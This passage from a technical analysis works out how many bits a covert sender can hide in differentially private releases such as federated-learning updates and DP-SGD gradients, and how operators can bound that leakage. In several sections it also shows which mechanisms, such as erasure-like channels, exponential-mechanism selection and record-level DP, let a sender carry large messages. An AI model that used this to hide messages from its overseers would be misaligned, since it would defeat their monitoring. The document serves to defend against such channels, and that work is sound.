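The receiver is wrong with probability $(P_{\mathrm{FA}}+P_{\mathrm{MD}})/2$, which must then be at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Hence

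$$\Pr[\text{correct}]\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The receiver can decode a one-bit message correctly at most 52.5% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 73.1% at $\varepsilon=1$, 98.2% at $\varepsilon=4$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon=8$. Randomized response on one bit reaches these limits. At $\varepsilon=8$ the receiver may misread as few as one message in about 3,000, so the guarantee gives a one-bit secret practically no protection.

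Most yes-or-no questions do not start at even odds. Since no output can multiply the receiver's odds by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, a "yes" that had probability $q$ beforehand has a probability afterwards of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}q}{e^{\varepsilon}q+1-q}.$$

A "yes" that started at 1% can reach 2.7% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 96.8% at $\varepsilon=8$.

The receiver's chance of decoding one bit correctly is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ or the larger of the two prior probabilities, whichever is higher. For example, suppose the receiver is 90% sure of "no" before seeing the output, which means odds of 9 to 1. At $\varepsilon=1$, no output can reduce those odds below 3.3 to 1, so "no" is always the best guess and the receiver is still right 90% of the time. The bound holds because the receiver's overall error rate is a weighted average of $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{MD}}$,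 so its minimum lies at a corner of the region that the two inequalities allow. That region has three corners: always guess "yes", always guess "no", or make both kinds of error at the rate $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

However, information can leak even when the success rate doesn't change. In the example, the receiver's belief in "yes" may have risen from 10% to 23%, which is enough to act on for some purposes.

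### Choosing among many messages

Now let there be $M$ equally likely messages. A decoding rule divides the possible outputs into regions $T_1,\dots,T_M$, and the receiver announces message $m$ when the output falls in $T_m$. The success rate is

$$s=\frac1M\sum_m P_m(T_m).$$

Under replacement, $P_m(T_m)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_j(T_m)$ for every other message $j$. There are $M-1$ of these inequalities for each $m$. Adding all of them up over $j$ and $m$ gives

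$$(M-1)\sum_m P_m(T_m)\le e^{\varepsilon}\sum_j\sum_{m\ne j}P_j(T_m).$$

The left side is $(M-1)Ms$. On the right, the inner sum is the probability that the receiver decodes message $j$ wrongly, because the output must land in some region. The double sum is therefore $M(1-s)$, and the inequality becomes $(M-1)s\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-s)$, or

$$s\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

When $M=2$, this bound equals the yes-or-no cap. A randomized decoding rule cannot exceed the general bound, because it is a random mixture of fixed rules and the bound applies to each of them.

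Bayes' rule gives the same cap for each output separately. A message starts with odds of 1 to $M-1$, and an output can multiply them by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so no output can leave the receiver more confident than the cap. This matters if the receiver can ignore most updates and act only on a clear one.

Randomized response attains the cap for every $M$. It releases the true message with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+M-1)$ and each of the others with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+M-1)$, and the receiver takes the output as the message. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, found this mechanism while looking for the most useful private answer to a query. Their example asks which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, with $\varepsilon=\ln 2$. When all six answers are equally likely,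 randomized response lets the user name the right city 2/7 of the time, or 28.6%. A geometric mechanism adapted from counting queries gives 22.4% at the same $\varepsilon$. Geometric noise favours answers close to the true one, which helps with counts but not here, because every wrong city is equally wrong.

The cap on the receiver's success rate depends strongly on message length. At $\varepsilon=8$, the receiver can correctly decode a 20-bit message (one of $2^{20}$, or about a million) from a single update at most 0.28% of the time, but an 8-bit message (one of 256) up to 92.1% of the time. At $\varepsilon=1$, the cap for the 8-bit message falls to 1.05%, compared with 0.39% for a blind guess.

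The success rate can reach one half when $M=e^{\varepsilon}+1$. At $\varepsilon=8$ that is about 2,982 messages, or 11.5 bits. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the loosest of the information caps, $1.443\,\varepsilon$ bits, is roughly the length of a message that can arrive intact half the time. The mutual information is lower because the receiver does not know which messages arrived intact.

Receivers sometimes get more than one guess. If the message is a six-digit access code and the lock allows three attempts, what counts is whether the code is among the receiver's three best candidates. Bayes' rule covers this too. A list of $k$ candidates starts with odds of $k$ to $M-k$, so the true message is on the list with probability at most

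$$\frac{k e^{\varepsilon}}{k e^{\varepsilon}+M-k}.$$

A single blind guess at the access code has a three-in-a-million chance of being right. At $\varepsilon=8$, the update can raise this chance to 0.89%. Both figures assume one guess. A receiver who can test guesses without limit, for example against a stolen encrypted file, is more likely to succeed, so the formula must then include the number of attempts.

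### When the guarantee compares with absence

Under add-or-remove, let $R$ again be the output distribution when the client is absent. Then $P_m(T_m)\le e^{\varepsilon}R(T_m)$, and since the regions do not overlap, the probabilities $R(T_m)$ add up to at most 1. Summing over the messages and dividing by $M$ gives

$$s\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{M}.$$

The proof also works if the sender uses absence as one of the messages. For large $M$, the cap it gives is nearly the same as the one for replacement. For small $M$, it can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $M=2$, for example, it is 1.36.

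One way out is to double $\varepsilon$ and use the replacement cap, which gives 88.1% for one bit at $\varepsilon=1$. The guarantee also applies to the receiver's mistakes, and that gives a better result. The probability of decoding message $m$ wrongly is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the output falls outside $T_m$ when the client is absent. Averaging over the messages,

$$1-s\ge e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac1M\right).$$

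For one bit at $\varepsilon=1$, success is then at most 81.6%. This second cap is lower than $e^{\varepsilon}/M$ only when $M$ is below $e^{\varepsilon}+1$. A version of randomized response that outputs a uniformly random message when the client is absent attains whichever cap is lower, so neither can be improved without knowing more about the mechanism.

| Number of messages | Blind guess | Replacement, ε = 1 | Add-or-remove, ε = 1 | Replacement, ε = 8 | Add-or-remove, ε = 8 |
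|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 99.97% | 99.98% |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1.05% | 1.06% | 92.1% | 99.97% |
| $2^{20}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00026% | 0.00026% | 0.28% | 0.28% |

The row for 256 messages shows how much the neighbour relation can matter. At $\varepsilon=8$, a guarantee under replacement means the receiver decodes at least 7.9% of one-byte messages incorrectly, while the same $\varepsilon$ under add-or-remove allows an error rate of one in 3,000.

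### Measuring a leak in guesses

Researchers on quantitative information flow, the study of how much programs leak, measure this kind of risk with min-entropy. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) explains it by comparing two attackers. Shannon entropy fits an attacker who can ask any number of questions of the form "is the secret in this set?", and it is roughly the number of questions the attacker needs. Min-entropy fits an attacker who gets one try at naming the secret, and it is $-\log_2$ of the chance that the best guess is right.

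Min-entropy leakage is the min-entropy before the observation minus the min-entropy after it. Since both are logarithms of success rates, this comes to

$$\log_2\frac{\Pr[\text{correct after seeing the output}]}{\Pr[\text{correct before}]}.$$

For a given mechanism it is largest when all messages are equally likely, because a receiver who could already guess well has less to gain. Dividing the $M$-message cap by the blind success rate of $1/M$ therefore gives the most that one entry can leak under replacement:

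$$\log_2\frac{M e^{\varepsilon}}{M-1+e^{\varepsilon}}\ \text{bits}.$$

The paper with the six-cities example proves this bound for a single individual. The proof rearranges the mechanism's table of probabilities until every message has the same chance of being decoded correctly, without changing the receiver's overall success rate or breaking the DP guarantee. The 2011 paper has a simpler bound for one individual, $\log_2 e^{\varepsilon}$, which the tighter bound approaches as $M$ grows. The simpler bound is still the right one for add-or-remove neighbours when there are many messages, where it is the cap $e^{\varepsilon}/M$ in other units.

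Min-entropy leakage and Shannon's mutual information are both measured in bits, but they can differ greatly for the same channel. For example, randomized response on $2^{20}$ messages at $\varepsilon=8$ has a min-entropy leakage of 11.5 bits and a mutual information of 0.029 bits. The min-entropy leakage is large because the success rate of a single guess rises from about one in a million to 0.28%, a factor of 2,972. The mutual information is small because 99.7% of the outputs name the wrong message. An operator therefore needs to know which measure a leakage figure in bits refers to.

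According to Alvim and colleagues' 2011 paper, Barthe and Köpf (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, were the first to connect differential privacy with min-entropy leakage about an entire database. They considered only whether each person is in the database. They found a bound, noted that it was not tight in general, and proved that no bound can hold for databases of every size. Alvim and colleagues then established the exact maximum. For $u$ entries, it is $u$ times the formula above, where $M$ is now the number of values an entry can take, and setting $u=1$ gives the cap for a single message.

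### What e^ε measures exactly

A receiver may have goals other than guessing the whole message. It may care about only one particular message, or be content with a close answer. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2022), in *Explaining ǫ in local differential privacy*, looked for a single number that covers all such goals.

An attacker is modeled by a prior probability for each secret and a gain function, which gives the attacker's gain from each action under each secret. The leak is the ratio of the attacker's best expected gain after seeing an output to the best expected gain before. This ratio can be averaged over outputs or taken for the output that most benefits the attacker. Fernandes and colleagues proved that, for any prior and any non-negative gain function, neither ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$. They also proved that no smaller number bounds both ratios when $\varepsilon$ is the lowest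 value that the mechanism satisfies. In this sense, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is a capacity, the largest factor by which any output can increase any attacker's best expected gain.

In their proof, the worst case involves an output whose probabilities under two messages differ by the full factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, and a receiver who is almost certain beforehand of the message that makes this output less likely. If the output occurs, the probability of the other message rises by a factor of nearly $e^{\varepsilon}$. The expected gain of an attacker who gains only when that other message is true rises by the same factor. A covert alarm that the sender almost never raises would fit this description.

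The theorem is about local DP, so it also covers a single sender under replacement. Fernandes and colleagues showed that the limit applies to any other secret correlated with the input. It holds even if the sender randomly scrambles the message before encoding it or only partly knows what the receiver wants to find out.

When only the average over outputs matters, $e^{\varepsilon}$ can greatly overstate the leak. The largest average leak over all priors and goals is called the Bayes capacity. It equals the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any message gives to that output. An attacker who makes one guess at equally likely messages always attains it, so the success rates in this section also bound the average leak for every other goal.

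### Does a smaller ε mean a smaller leak?

Fernandes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a survey question that has three answers: yes, maybe and no. They compare two mechanisms. The geometric mechanism G has these probabilities:

| True answer | Output "yes" | Output "maybe" | Output "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Maybe | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

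The other, R, is randomized response, which releases the true answer with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. The largest ratio within a column is 4 for G and 3 for R, so G satisfies DP with $\varepsilon=\ln 4\approx1.39$ and R with $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx1.10$. R is more private by that measure because its $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

Suppose an attacker considers all three answers equally likely and makes one guess. With G, the best strategy is to guess the answer it outputs, which succeeds with probability $\frac13\left(\frac23+\frac13+\frac23\right)=\frac59$, or 55.6%. With R, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time, so the mechanism with the smaller $\varepsilon$ leaks more. The order is the same for the most revealing output alone, which can make this attacker at most 57.1% sure of an answer with G and 60% with R.

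This is consistent with the caps. For three messages, success is capped at 66.7% for G ($\varepsilon=\ln 4$) and 60% for R ($\varepsilon=\ln 3$). R attains its cap, but G stays well below its own. G has the larger $\varepsilon$ because it distinguishes yes from no more sharply than R does, but that hardly helps the receiver recognize a "maybe".

A covert sender is not obliged to use all three answers, however, and that can reverse the order. If the sender drops "maybe" and uses only yes and no, equally often, the receiver is right 75% of the time through G and 70% through R. The capacities can also be worked out from the same probabilities, and they agree with $\varepsilon$ about which mechanism is leakier:

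| Measure of the leak | G | R |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{\varepsilon}$, the worst case over outputs, priors and goals | 4 | 3 |
| One guess, three equally likely messages | 55.6% | 60% |
| One guess, yes or no only | 75% | 70% |
| Capacity | 0.232 bits | 0.214 bits |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that R is generally safer, because it can never leak by a factor of more than 3, but that G is generally better if only average gains matter. For a covert channel, the choice depends on which harm the operator wants to prevent. If the receiver can wait for one favourable output and then act on it, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the relevant figure. If the harm grows with the number of messages that arrive correctly, the success rate is more relevant. The operator should compute that rate for short messages as well as long ones, because the sender will pick whichever set of messages works best.

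So $\varepsilon$ is reliable for setting a limit but less reliable for comparing two mechanisms whose probabilities are known. Lowering the permitted $\varepsilon$ lowers the cap on success for every number of messages, but a mechanism with $\varepsilon=1.1$ does not necessarily leak less to a particular receiver than one with $\varepsilon=1.4$.

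## What changes when δ is above zero or the noise is Gaussian?

The caps derived so far require $\delta=0$, which Gaussian noise never satisfies. The ratio of two Gaussian densities with different centres grows without limit as the output moves further out, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds it. Since such distant outputs are very rare, people who use Gaussian noise quote an $\varepsilon$ with a small $\delta$, such as $10^{-5}$. An operator can infer little from that pair about the number of hidden bits, even though the noise itself limits them well.

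### A pair (ε, δ) does not cap the bits

Suppose the erasure channel of Cuff and Yu releases the whole message with probability $\delta$ and a blank otherwise. Switching from one message to another changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most $\delta$, so the channel satisfies $(0,\delta)$-DP, and hence $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP for every $\varepsilon$. With $N$ possible messages, its capacity is $\delta\log N$, which grows without limit as $N$ grows, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone cannot give a finite bound on capacity.

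For example, an update to a model with 31 million parameters, at 32 bits each, is about $10^9$ bits long. If a mechanism releases it intact with probability $10^{-5}$ and otherwise releases nothing, the capacity is about 10,000 bits per run, even though $\varepsilon=0$. The receiver gets all $10^9$ bits in about one run in 100,000 and nothing in the rest.

If the number of messages or outputs is bounded, Lemma 3 of Cuff and Yu limits the capacity of any $(0,\delta)$-DP mechanism to

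$$2h(\delta)+2\delta\ln\big(\min\{|\mathcal Y|,\,|\mathcal X|+1\}\big)\ \text{nats},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of messages, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of outputs and $h$ is the entropy of a biased coin, here in nats. In the example this comes to 20,000 bits, twice what the erasure channel conveys. The contraction theorem of Asoodeh and colleagues closes the gap. With a positive $\delta$, it says that at most a share $1-(1-\delta)e^{-\varepsilon}$ of the input's information survives. At $\varepsilon=0$ that share is $\delta$, so an input of $\log N$ bits conveys at most $\delta\log N$, which is exactly the erasure channel's capacity.

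Both results become much weaker when $\varepsilon$ is positive. Lemma 3 then applies only after converting the guarantee to $\varepsilon=0$, which raises $\delta$ to $1-2(1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 0.46 at $\varepsilon=1$. The surviving share in the contraction theorem is 63% at $\varepsilon=1$. With either result, the bound for a $10^9$-bit update would be hundreds of millions of bits.

A direct argument does better. Let $R$ be the output distribution under some fixed message (or when the client is absent, under add-or-remove). For every message $x$, the part of $P_x$ that exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}R$ has a total probability of at most $\delta$. Now suppose a helper tells the receiver whether the output came from this excess part. The hint conveys at most $h(\delta)$ nats. If the output did come from the excess, it reveals at most the whole message, $\ln N$ nats. Otherwise its probability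 is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1-\delta)$ times that under $R$, so the argument for the $\varepsilon$-nat cap applies again. For $\delta$ up to a half, the total is

$$I\le\varepsilon+\delta\ln N+h(\delta)+\ln\frac1{1-\delta}\ \text{nats}.$$

At $\delta=10^{-5}$ the last two terms are negligible. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a $10^9$-bit update, $\varepsilon$ contributes 1.4 bits to the cap and $\delta$ contributes 10,000. The operator would need a $\delta$ below $10^{-9}$ to bring $\delta$'s contribution below one bit. The usual advice for choosing $\delta$ depends on the number of people in the data set but not on the length of the output.

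Duchi and Rogers (2019) encountered the same problem in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, which studies how accurately anyone can estimate statistics from locally private data. They remark that when the privacy guarantee fails, "it is possible to release infinite information". Their bound on mutual information under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP therefore requires a finite set of inputs and a very small $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=1$ and inputs of $10^9$ bits, $\delta$ would have to be below about $2\times10^{-18}$.

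### Decoding success rises by at most δ

The receiver's success rate is much less sensitive to $\delta$. For $M$ equally likely messages with decoding regions $T_m$, the guarantee under replacement is now

$$P_m(T_m)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_j(T_m)+\delta$$

for every other message $j$. Adding these inequalities over all $j$ and $m$, as in the case $\delta=0$, gives $(M-1)s\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-s)+(M-1)\delta$ for the success rate $s$, and hence

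$$s\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+(M-1)\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

This bound exceeds the cap for $\delta=0$ by less than $\delta$. One mechanism attains the bound exactly. With probability $\delta$ it publishes the message, marked as genuine, and otherwise it uses randomized response. Under add-or-remove, the same reasoning gives $s\le e^{\varepsilon}/M+\delta$. Duchi and Rogers prove a related fact, that every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP channel is within $\delta$ of some $\varepsilon$-DP channel in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

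At $\varepsilon=8$, a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ leaves the cap for a one-byte message at 92.1%. At $\varepsilon=1$, it raises the cap for a 20-bit message about fivefold, from 0.00026% to 0.00126%, but the receiver can still succeed at most about once in 79,000 attempts. As messages get longer, the cap approaches $\delta$ but does not fall below it.

Whether one chance in 100,000 is acceptable depends on what could leak. An operator might tolerate it for a single access code, but the same chance applies to a message of $10^9$ bits. Correctly decoding either one counts as a single success in the success rate.

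### Gaussian noise caps the bits at any model size

A Gaussian mechanism never releases the update intact, and its capacity has a finite bound. If the receiver in the federated round subtracts every honest client's update, it is left with the sender's clipped update plus noise of standard deviation $zS$ in each of the $d$ coordinates.

The mutual information is the entropy of this sum minus the entropy of the noise. Clipping keeps the mean squared length of the sender's part at or below $S^2$, so that of the sum is at most $S^2+dz^2S^2$. For a given mean squared length, the distribution with the highest entropy is a Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate. The entropy of the sum is then at most $\frac d2\ln\big(2\pi e(z^2S^2+S^2/d)\big)$, while the noise has entropy $\frac d2\ln(2\pi e z^2S^2)$. Subtracting gives

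$$C\le\frac d2\ln\!\left(1+\frac1{dz^2}\right)\le\frac1{2z^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

The second step uses $\ln(1+x)\le x$. The clipping norm cancels because the noise grows in proportion to it.

Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024) give the same formula in different notation in *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy*, and they point out that clipping provides the limit on signal power that the formula needs. They also prove that if the only limits are on the average squared lengths of the signal and the noise, no other additive noise gives a lower capacity than independent Gaussian noise.

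| Parameters in the model | z = 1 | z = 0.3 | z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 1.8 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 0.69 bits | 5.4 bits | 17.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.72 bits | 7.97 bits | 68.8 bits |
| 10 million | 0.72 bits | 8.0 bits | 72.1 bits |

A larger model has more coordinates, but the sender must divide the same total length $S$ among them, so the signal in each coordinate shrinks while the noise stays at $zS$. The noise multiplier matters far more than the model's size, since halving $z$ in a large model quadruples the cap.

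The decoding success rate also has a cap that depends only on $z$ and the number of messages. For a yes-or-no message, the sender does best with two updates of length $S$ in opposite directions, since clipped updates can be at most $2S$ apart. The receiver then decodes correctly with probability $\Phi(1/z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 84.1% at $z=1$ and 99.96% at $z=0.3$.

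For more messages, it helps to use Gaussian DP, a variant that Sarwate and colleagues describe. It replaces the two straight-line limits on false alarms and missed detections with the exact error curve for telling apart two normal distributions. By that curve, a set of outputs with probability $a$ when the client is absent has probability at most $\Phi(1/z+\Phi^{-1}(a))$ under any message. The $M$ decoding regions together have probability 1 when the client is absent. Because the curve is concave, the average success rate is highest when each region has probability $1/M$, so

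$$s\le\Phi\!\left(\frac1z+\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac1M\right)\right).$$

At $z=1$, the receiver can decode a one-byte message at most 4.8% of the time and a 20-bit message at most 0.0084% of the time. At $z=0.3$ these caps rise to 75% and 7.6%.

### A privacy parameter that does cap the bits

Other forms of differential privacy describe Gaussian noise with a single number. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced one called zero-concentrated DP, or zCDP. It uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are:

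$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y P(y)^{\alpha}\,Q(y)^{1-\alpha},$$

with an integral for continuous outputs. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to outputs that strongly favour $P$. A mechanism satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if $D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)\le\rho\alpha$ for every $\alpha>1$ and every pair of neighbours.

Letting $\alpha$ approach 1 shows that the KL divergence between neighbours is at most $\rho$. A single sender's capacity is at most the largest such divergence, so it is at most $\rho$ nats, or $1.443\,\rho$ bits. This holds under either neighbour relation and for any number of messages. Bun and Steinke's theorem about whole databases gives the same cap for a database with one entry. They call such limits an unfortunate consequence of zCDP, because a mechanism that must convey little information cannot be very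 accurate on a small data set.

For Gaussian noise, $\rho$ is the squared distance between the two noiseless outputs divided by twice the noise variance. Under the add-or-remove relation, that distance is at most $S$, so $\rho=1/(2z^2)$, which is the same as the capacity bound for large models. Under replacement, the distance can be $2S$, so $\rho=2/z^2$. The second figure is a valid cap on capacity but at least four times too high, so an operator should find out which neighbour relation a quoted $\rho$ assumes.

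The erasure channel fails zCDP for every finite $\rho$ because some of its outputs are possible under one message and impossible under another. Some useful mechanisms fail it for a similar reason. Suppose a system collects text strings from clients, adds noise to each string's count, and publishes the strings whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The designer sets the threshold high enough that a string from only one client is published with probability at most $\delta$. A sender who submits a long coded string then has something very close to an erasure channel. According to Bun and Steinke, most differentially private algorithms in the literature satisfy zCDP, and the main exceptions are "stability-based" techniques, a family that includes this kind of histogram.

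Bun and Steinke also define an approximate version of zCDP that accommodates these techniques by allowing a catastrophic failure with probability $\delta$. A $\rho$ quoted with a $\delta$ therefore does not cap the number of bits the channel can carry.

### How misleading the reported ε can be

Operators often see only the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of a Gaussian mechanism. Ngo and colleagues use an exact formula for the smallest $\delta$ that is possible at each $\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is the distance between the two noiseless outputs divided by the noise's standard deviation, the formula is

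$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac\mu2-\frac\varepsilon\mu\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac\mu2-\frac\varepsilon\mu\right).$$

For one release with $z=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the exact Gaussian conversion gives $\varepsilon\approx4.4$ under add-or-remove, where $\mu=1$, and $\varepsilon\approx10$ under replacement, where $\mu=2$. A simpler conversion from zCDP, $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$, is looser but still valid, and gives 5.3 under add-or-remove. The same release can therefore be reported with any of these three values of $\varepsilon$.

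None of them is close to its capacity in nats. The next table uses add-or-remove adjacency and $\delta=10^{-5}$, and its last column shows the error from treating $\varepsilon$ as a capacity in nats.

| z | ρ | Capacity at most | Reported ε | ε misread as nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.080 bits | 1.27 | 1.8 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 bits | 4.4 | 6.3 bits |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 8.0 bits | 19.1 | 27.6 bits |

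The misreading is almost nine times too high at $z=1$ and 23 times too high at $z=3$, because $\varepsilon$ describes rare outputs, while the KL divergence is an average. Bun and Steinke explain that for Gaussian noise, the log-ratio of an output's probabilities under two neighbours has mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. At $z=1$ the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 lies 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

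An operator cannot rely on the 6.3-bit figure as a safety margin, because some channels with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have a much higher capacity. An erasure channel with $\delta=10^{-5}$ also satisfies DP with $\varepsilon=4.4$, and its capacity for a $10^9$-bit update is 10,000 bits, about 1,600 times that figure. The Gaussian mechanism has a capacity of less than one bit, but an operator who knows only the pair (4.4, $10^{-5}$) cannot tell it apart from the erasure channel.

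A single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair is safer to use for bounding decoding success, but the bound is still loose. At $z=1$, it implies that the receiver can decode at most 31% of one-byte messages, compared with at most 4.8% from the full error curve.

### Bounding the information from the whole curve

A mechanism satisfies many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once. Sarwate and colleagues note that it is customary to report only one of them, the $\varepsilon$ for some small $\delta$. The full curve $\delta(\varepsilon)$ contains enough information to bound the KL divergence. Ngo and colleagues prove that any two neighbouring output distributions satisfy

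$$D(P\Vert Q)\le\int_0^{\infty}(1+e^{-\varepsilon})\,\delta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\ \text{nats}.$$

The capacity for a single sender is therefore also at most this integral. Unlike the formula for Gaussian noise, the integral bound applies to any mechanism whose curve is known, including one that mixes several kinds of noise.

For the Gaussian mechanism at $z=1$ under add-or-remove, $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is 0.38 at $\varepsilon=0$, 0.13 at 1, 0.021 at 2 and 0.0015 at 3. It falls fast enough that the integral is finite and equals exactly 0.5 nats, which is $\rho$. For the erasure channel, $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the same at every $\varepsilon$, so the integral is infinite. A single reported pair fixes only one point on the curve. At larger $\varepsilon$, $\delta(\varepsilon)$ cannot rise, but it may stay constant.

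For a system that uses Gaussian noise, an operator should ask for the noise multiplier $z$ and check that it is measured relative to the clipping norm of one client's whole update. The cap for one release is then $0.72/z^2$ bits. For other mechanisms, either a $\rho$ with no accompanying $\delta$ or the whole curve serves the same purpose if the neighbour relation is known. If the operator has only an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair, they can solve the formula above for $z$ when the pair describes a single Gaussian release under a known neighbour relation. If the mechanism is unknown, the only general cap is roughly $1.443\,\varepsilon + \delta L$ bits, where $L$ is the length of the update in bits.

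## Why does record-level DP say nothing about a sender who controls the whole update?

A noise multiplier caps the hidden bits in an update only if it is defined relative to the clipping norm of one client's whole update. Many federated systems instead clip and add noise per training example, because each person they protect appears in a single record. A hospital may compute one update from 10,000 patient records. At $\varepsilon=1$, record-level DP limits what that update reveals about any one patient.

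If the hospital's own software is the sender, this guarantee can fail to limit the message in two ways. The software may choose the records and let the DP mechanism run as designed, but the mechanism protects only single records, which is too small a unit. Or the software may write the update itself, in which case the mechanism may not run at all. The two failures differ in size and need different remedies.

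### Honest noise, sized for one record

Cuff and Yu give an example of the first failure. A curator holds $n$ yes-or-no entries and publishes their mean. One entry can shift the mean by at most $1/n$, so adding Laplace noise (a symmetric distribution with exponential tails) of scale $1/(n\varepsilon)$ gives $\varepsilon$-DP. Suppose all the entries are copies of the same bit. The mean before noise is then 0 or 1, and a receiver who rounds the published number to the nearer of the two gets the bit wrong with probability $\frac12e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$. With 20 entries and $\varepsilon=1$, that happens about once in 44,000 releases. If the sender wrote just one of the entries, the receiver could recover the bit correctly at most 73.1% of the time at the same $\varepsilon$.

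The general rule is known as group privacy. Take two data sets $x_0$ and $x_n$ that differ in $n$ records, and turn one into the other by changing a single record at a time. Each step costs a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so for every set of outputs $T$,

$$P_{x_0}(T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{x_1}(T)\le e^{2\varepsilon}P_{x_2}(T)\le\dots\le e^{n\varepsilon}P_{x_n}(T).$$

The guarantee for a sender who writes $n$ records is therefore $n\varepsilon$, and the caps for a single sender apply with $n\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For 10,000 records at $\varepsilon=1$, the first cap is 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. The exact cap is only slightly lower at this size, at 9,990 nats.

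A positive $\delta$ weakens the guarantee further. Cuff and Yu give the $\delta$ for $n$ records as $\delta(e^{n\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this exceeds 1 once the sender writes 13 records, and any mechanism satisfies a guarantee with $\delta$ above 1.

Multiplying a cap on the bits per record by the number of records does not bound the total, as a counterexample from Cuff and Yu shows. Their mechanism reads two entries. If the entries are equal, it publishes their common value with a small probability $p$. If they differ, it publishes a marker for "different" with the same probability. Otherwise it publishes a blank. Someone who knows one entry and sees the output learns at most whether the other entry matches, which is worth no more than $p$ bits. But a sender who writes both entries can make them equal, so that the output reveals the whole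 value with probability $p$. The capacity for the pair therefore grows without limit as the number of possible values increases.

### How much of the 10,000 nats can a sender use?

A large upper bound may only reflect a loose derivation, so it helps to look for mechanisms that come near it. The simplest to check is randomized response on one bit per record, which flips each of 10,000 bits independently with probability 0.269 and publishes the results. Changing one record changes the probabilities for only one published bit, by a factor of at most $e$, so the release satisfies record-level DP at $\varepsilon=1$. Each published bit still conveys 0.160 bits about the original, or about 1,600 bits in total. A sender with a good error-correcting code could reliably transmit most of that.

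Longer records let a sender transmit far more. Suppose each record is a 7,000-bit string and the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for private selection, selects a common string. It picks string $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon c_y/2}$, where $c_y$ is the number of records equal to $y$. Replacing one record changes any count by at most one, so each string's weight and the total weight of all strings change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The selection is therefore $\varepsilon$-DP.

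On ordinary data, where few records coincide, this mechanism outputs something close to a random string. But a sender can write the same message into all 10,000 records. At $\varepsilon=1$ the message then has weight $e^{5000}$, or about $2^{7213}$, and the roughly $2^{7000}$ other strings each have weight 1, so the mechanism picks a wrong string with probability about $2^{-213}$. A mechanism with record-level DP at $\varepsilon=1$ can therefore deliver a 7,000-bit message almost without error, which is about half the 14,400-bit limit from group privacy.

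Cuff and Yu's noisy mean, computed over 10,000 records at $\varepsilon=1$, conveys less, only about 11 bits, because it is a single number with limited precision. But the two mechanisms have the same record-level $\varepsilon$, so an operator who knows only $\varepsilon$ has to allow for the larger number of bits.

### DP-SGD with a batch of chosen examples

Deep-learning systems usually get record-level DP from differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that combine differential privacy with encrypted training, describe how it works. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the model's error) and moves the parameters a little. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient $g_j$ for each example and scales it down if it is longer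 than a fixed length $K$. It then adds Gaussian noise. For a batch of $B$ examples, the noisy sum is

$$G=\sum_{j=1}^{B} g_j\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{K}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\,z^2K^2\mathbf I\right).$$

This is the formula for the federated round again, with one example in place of one client.

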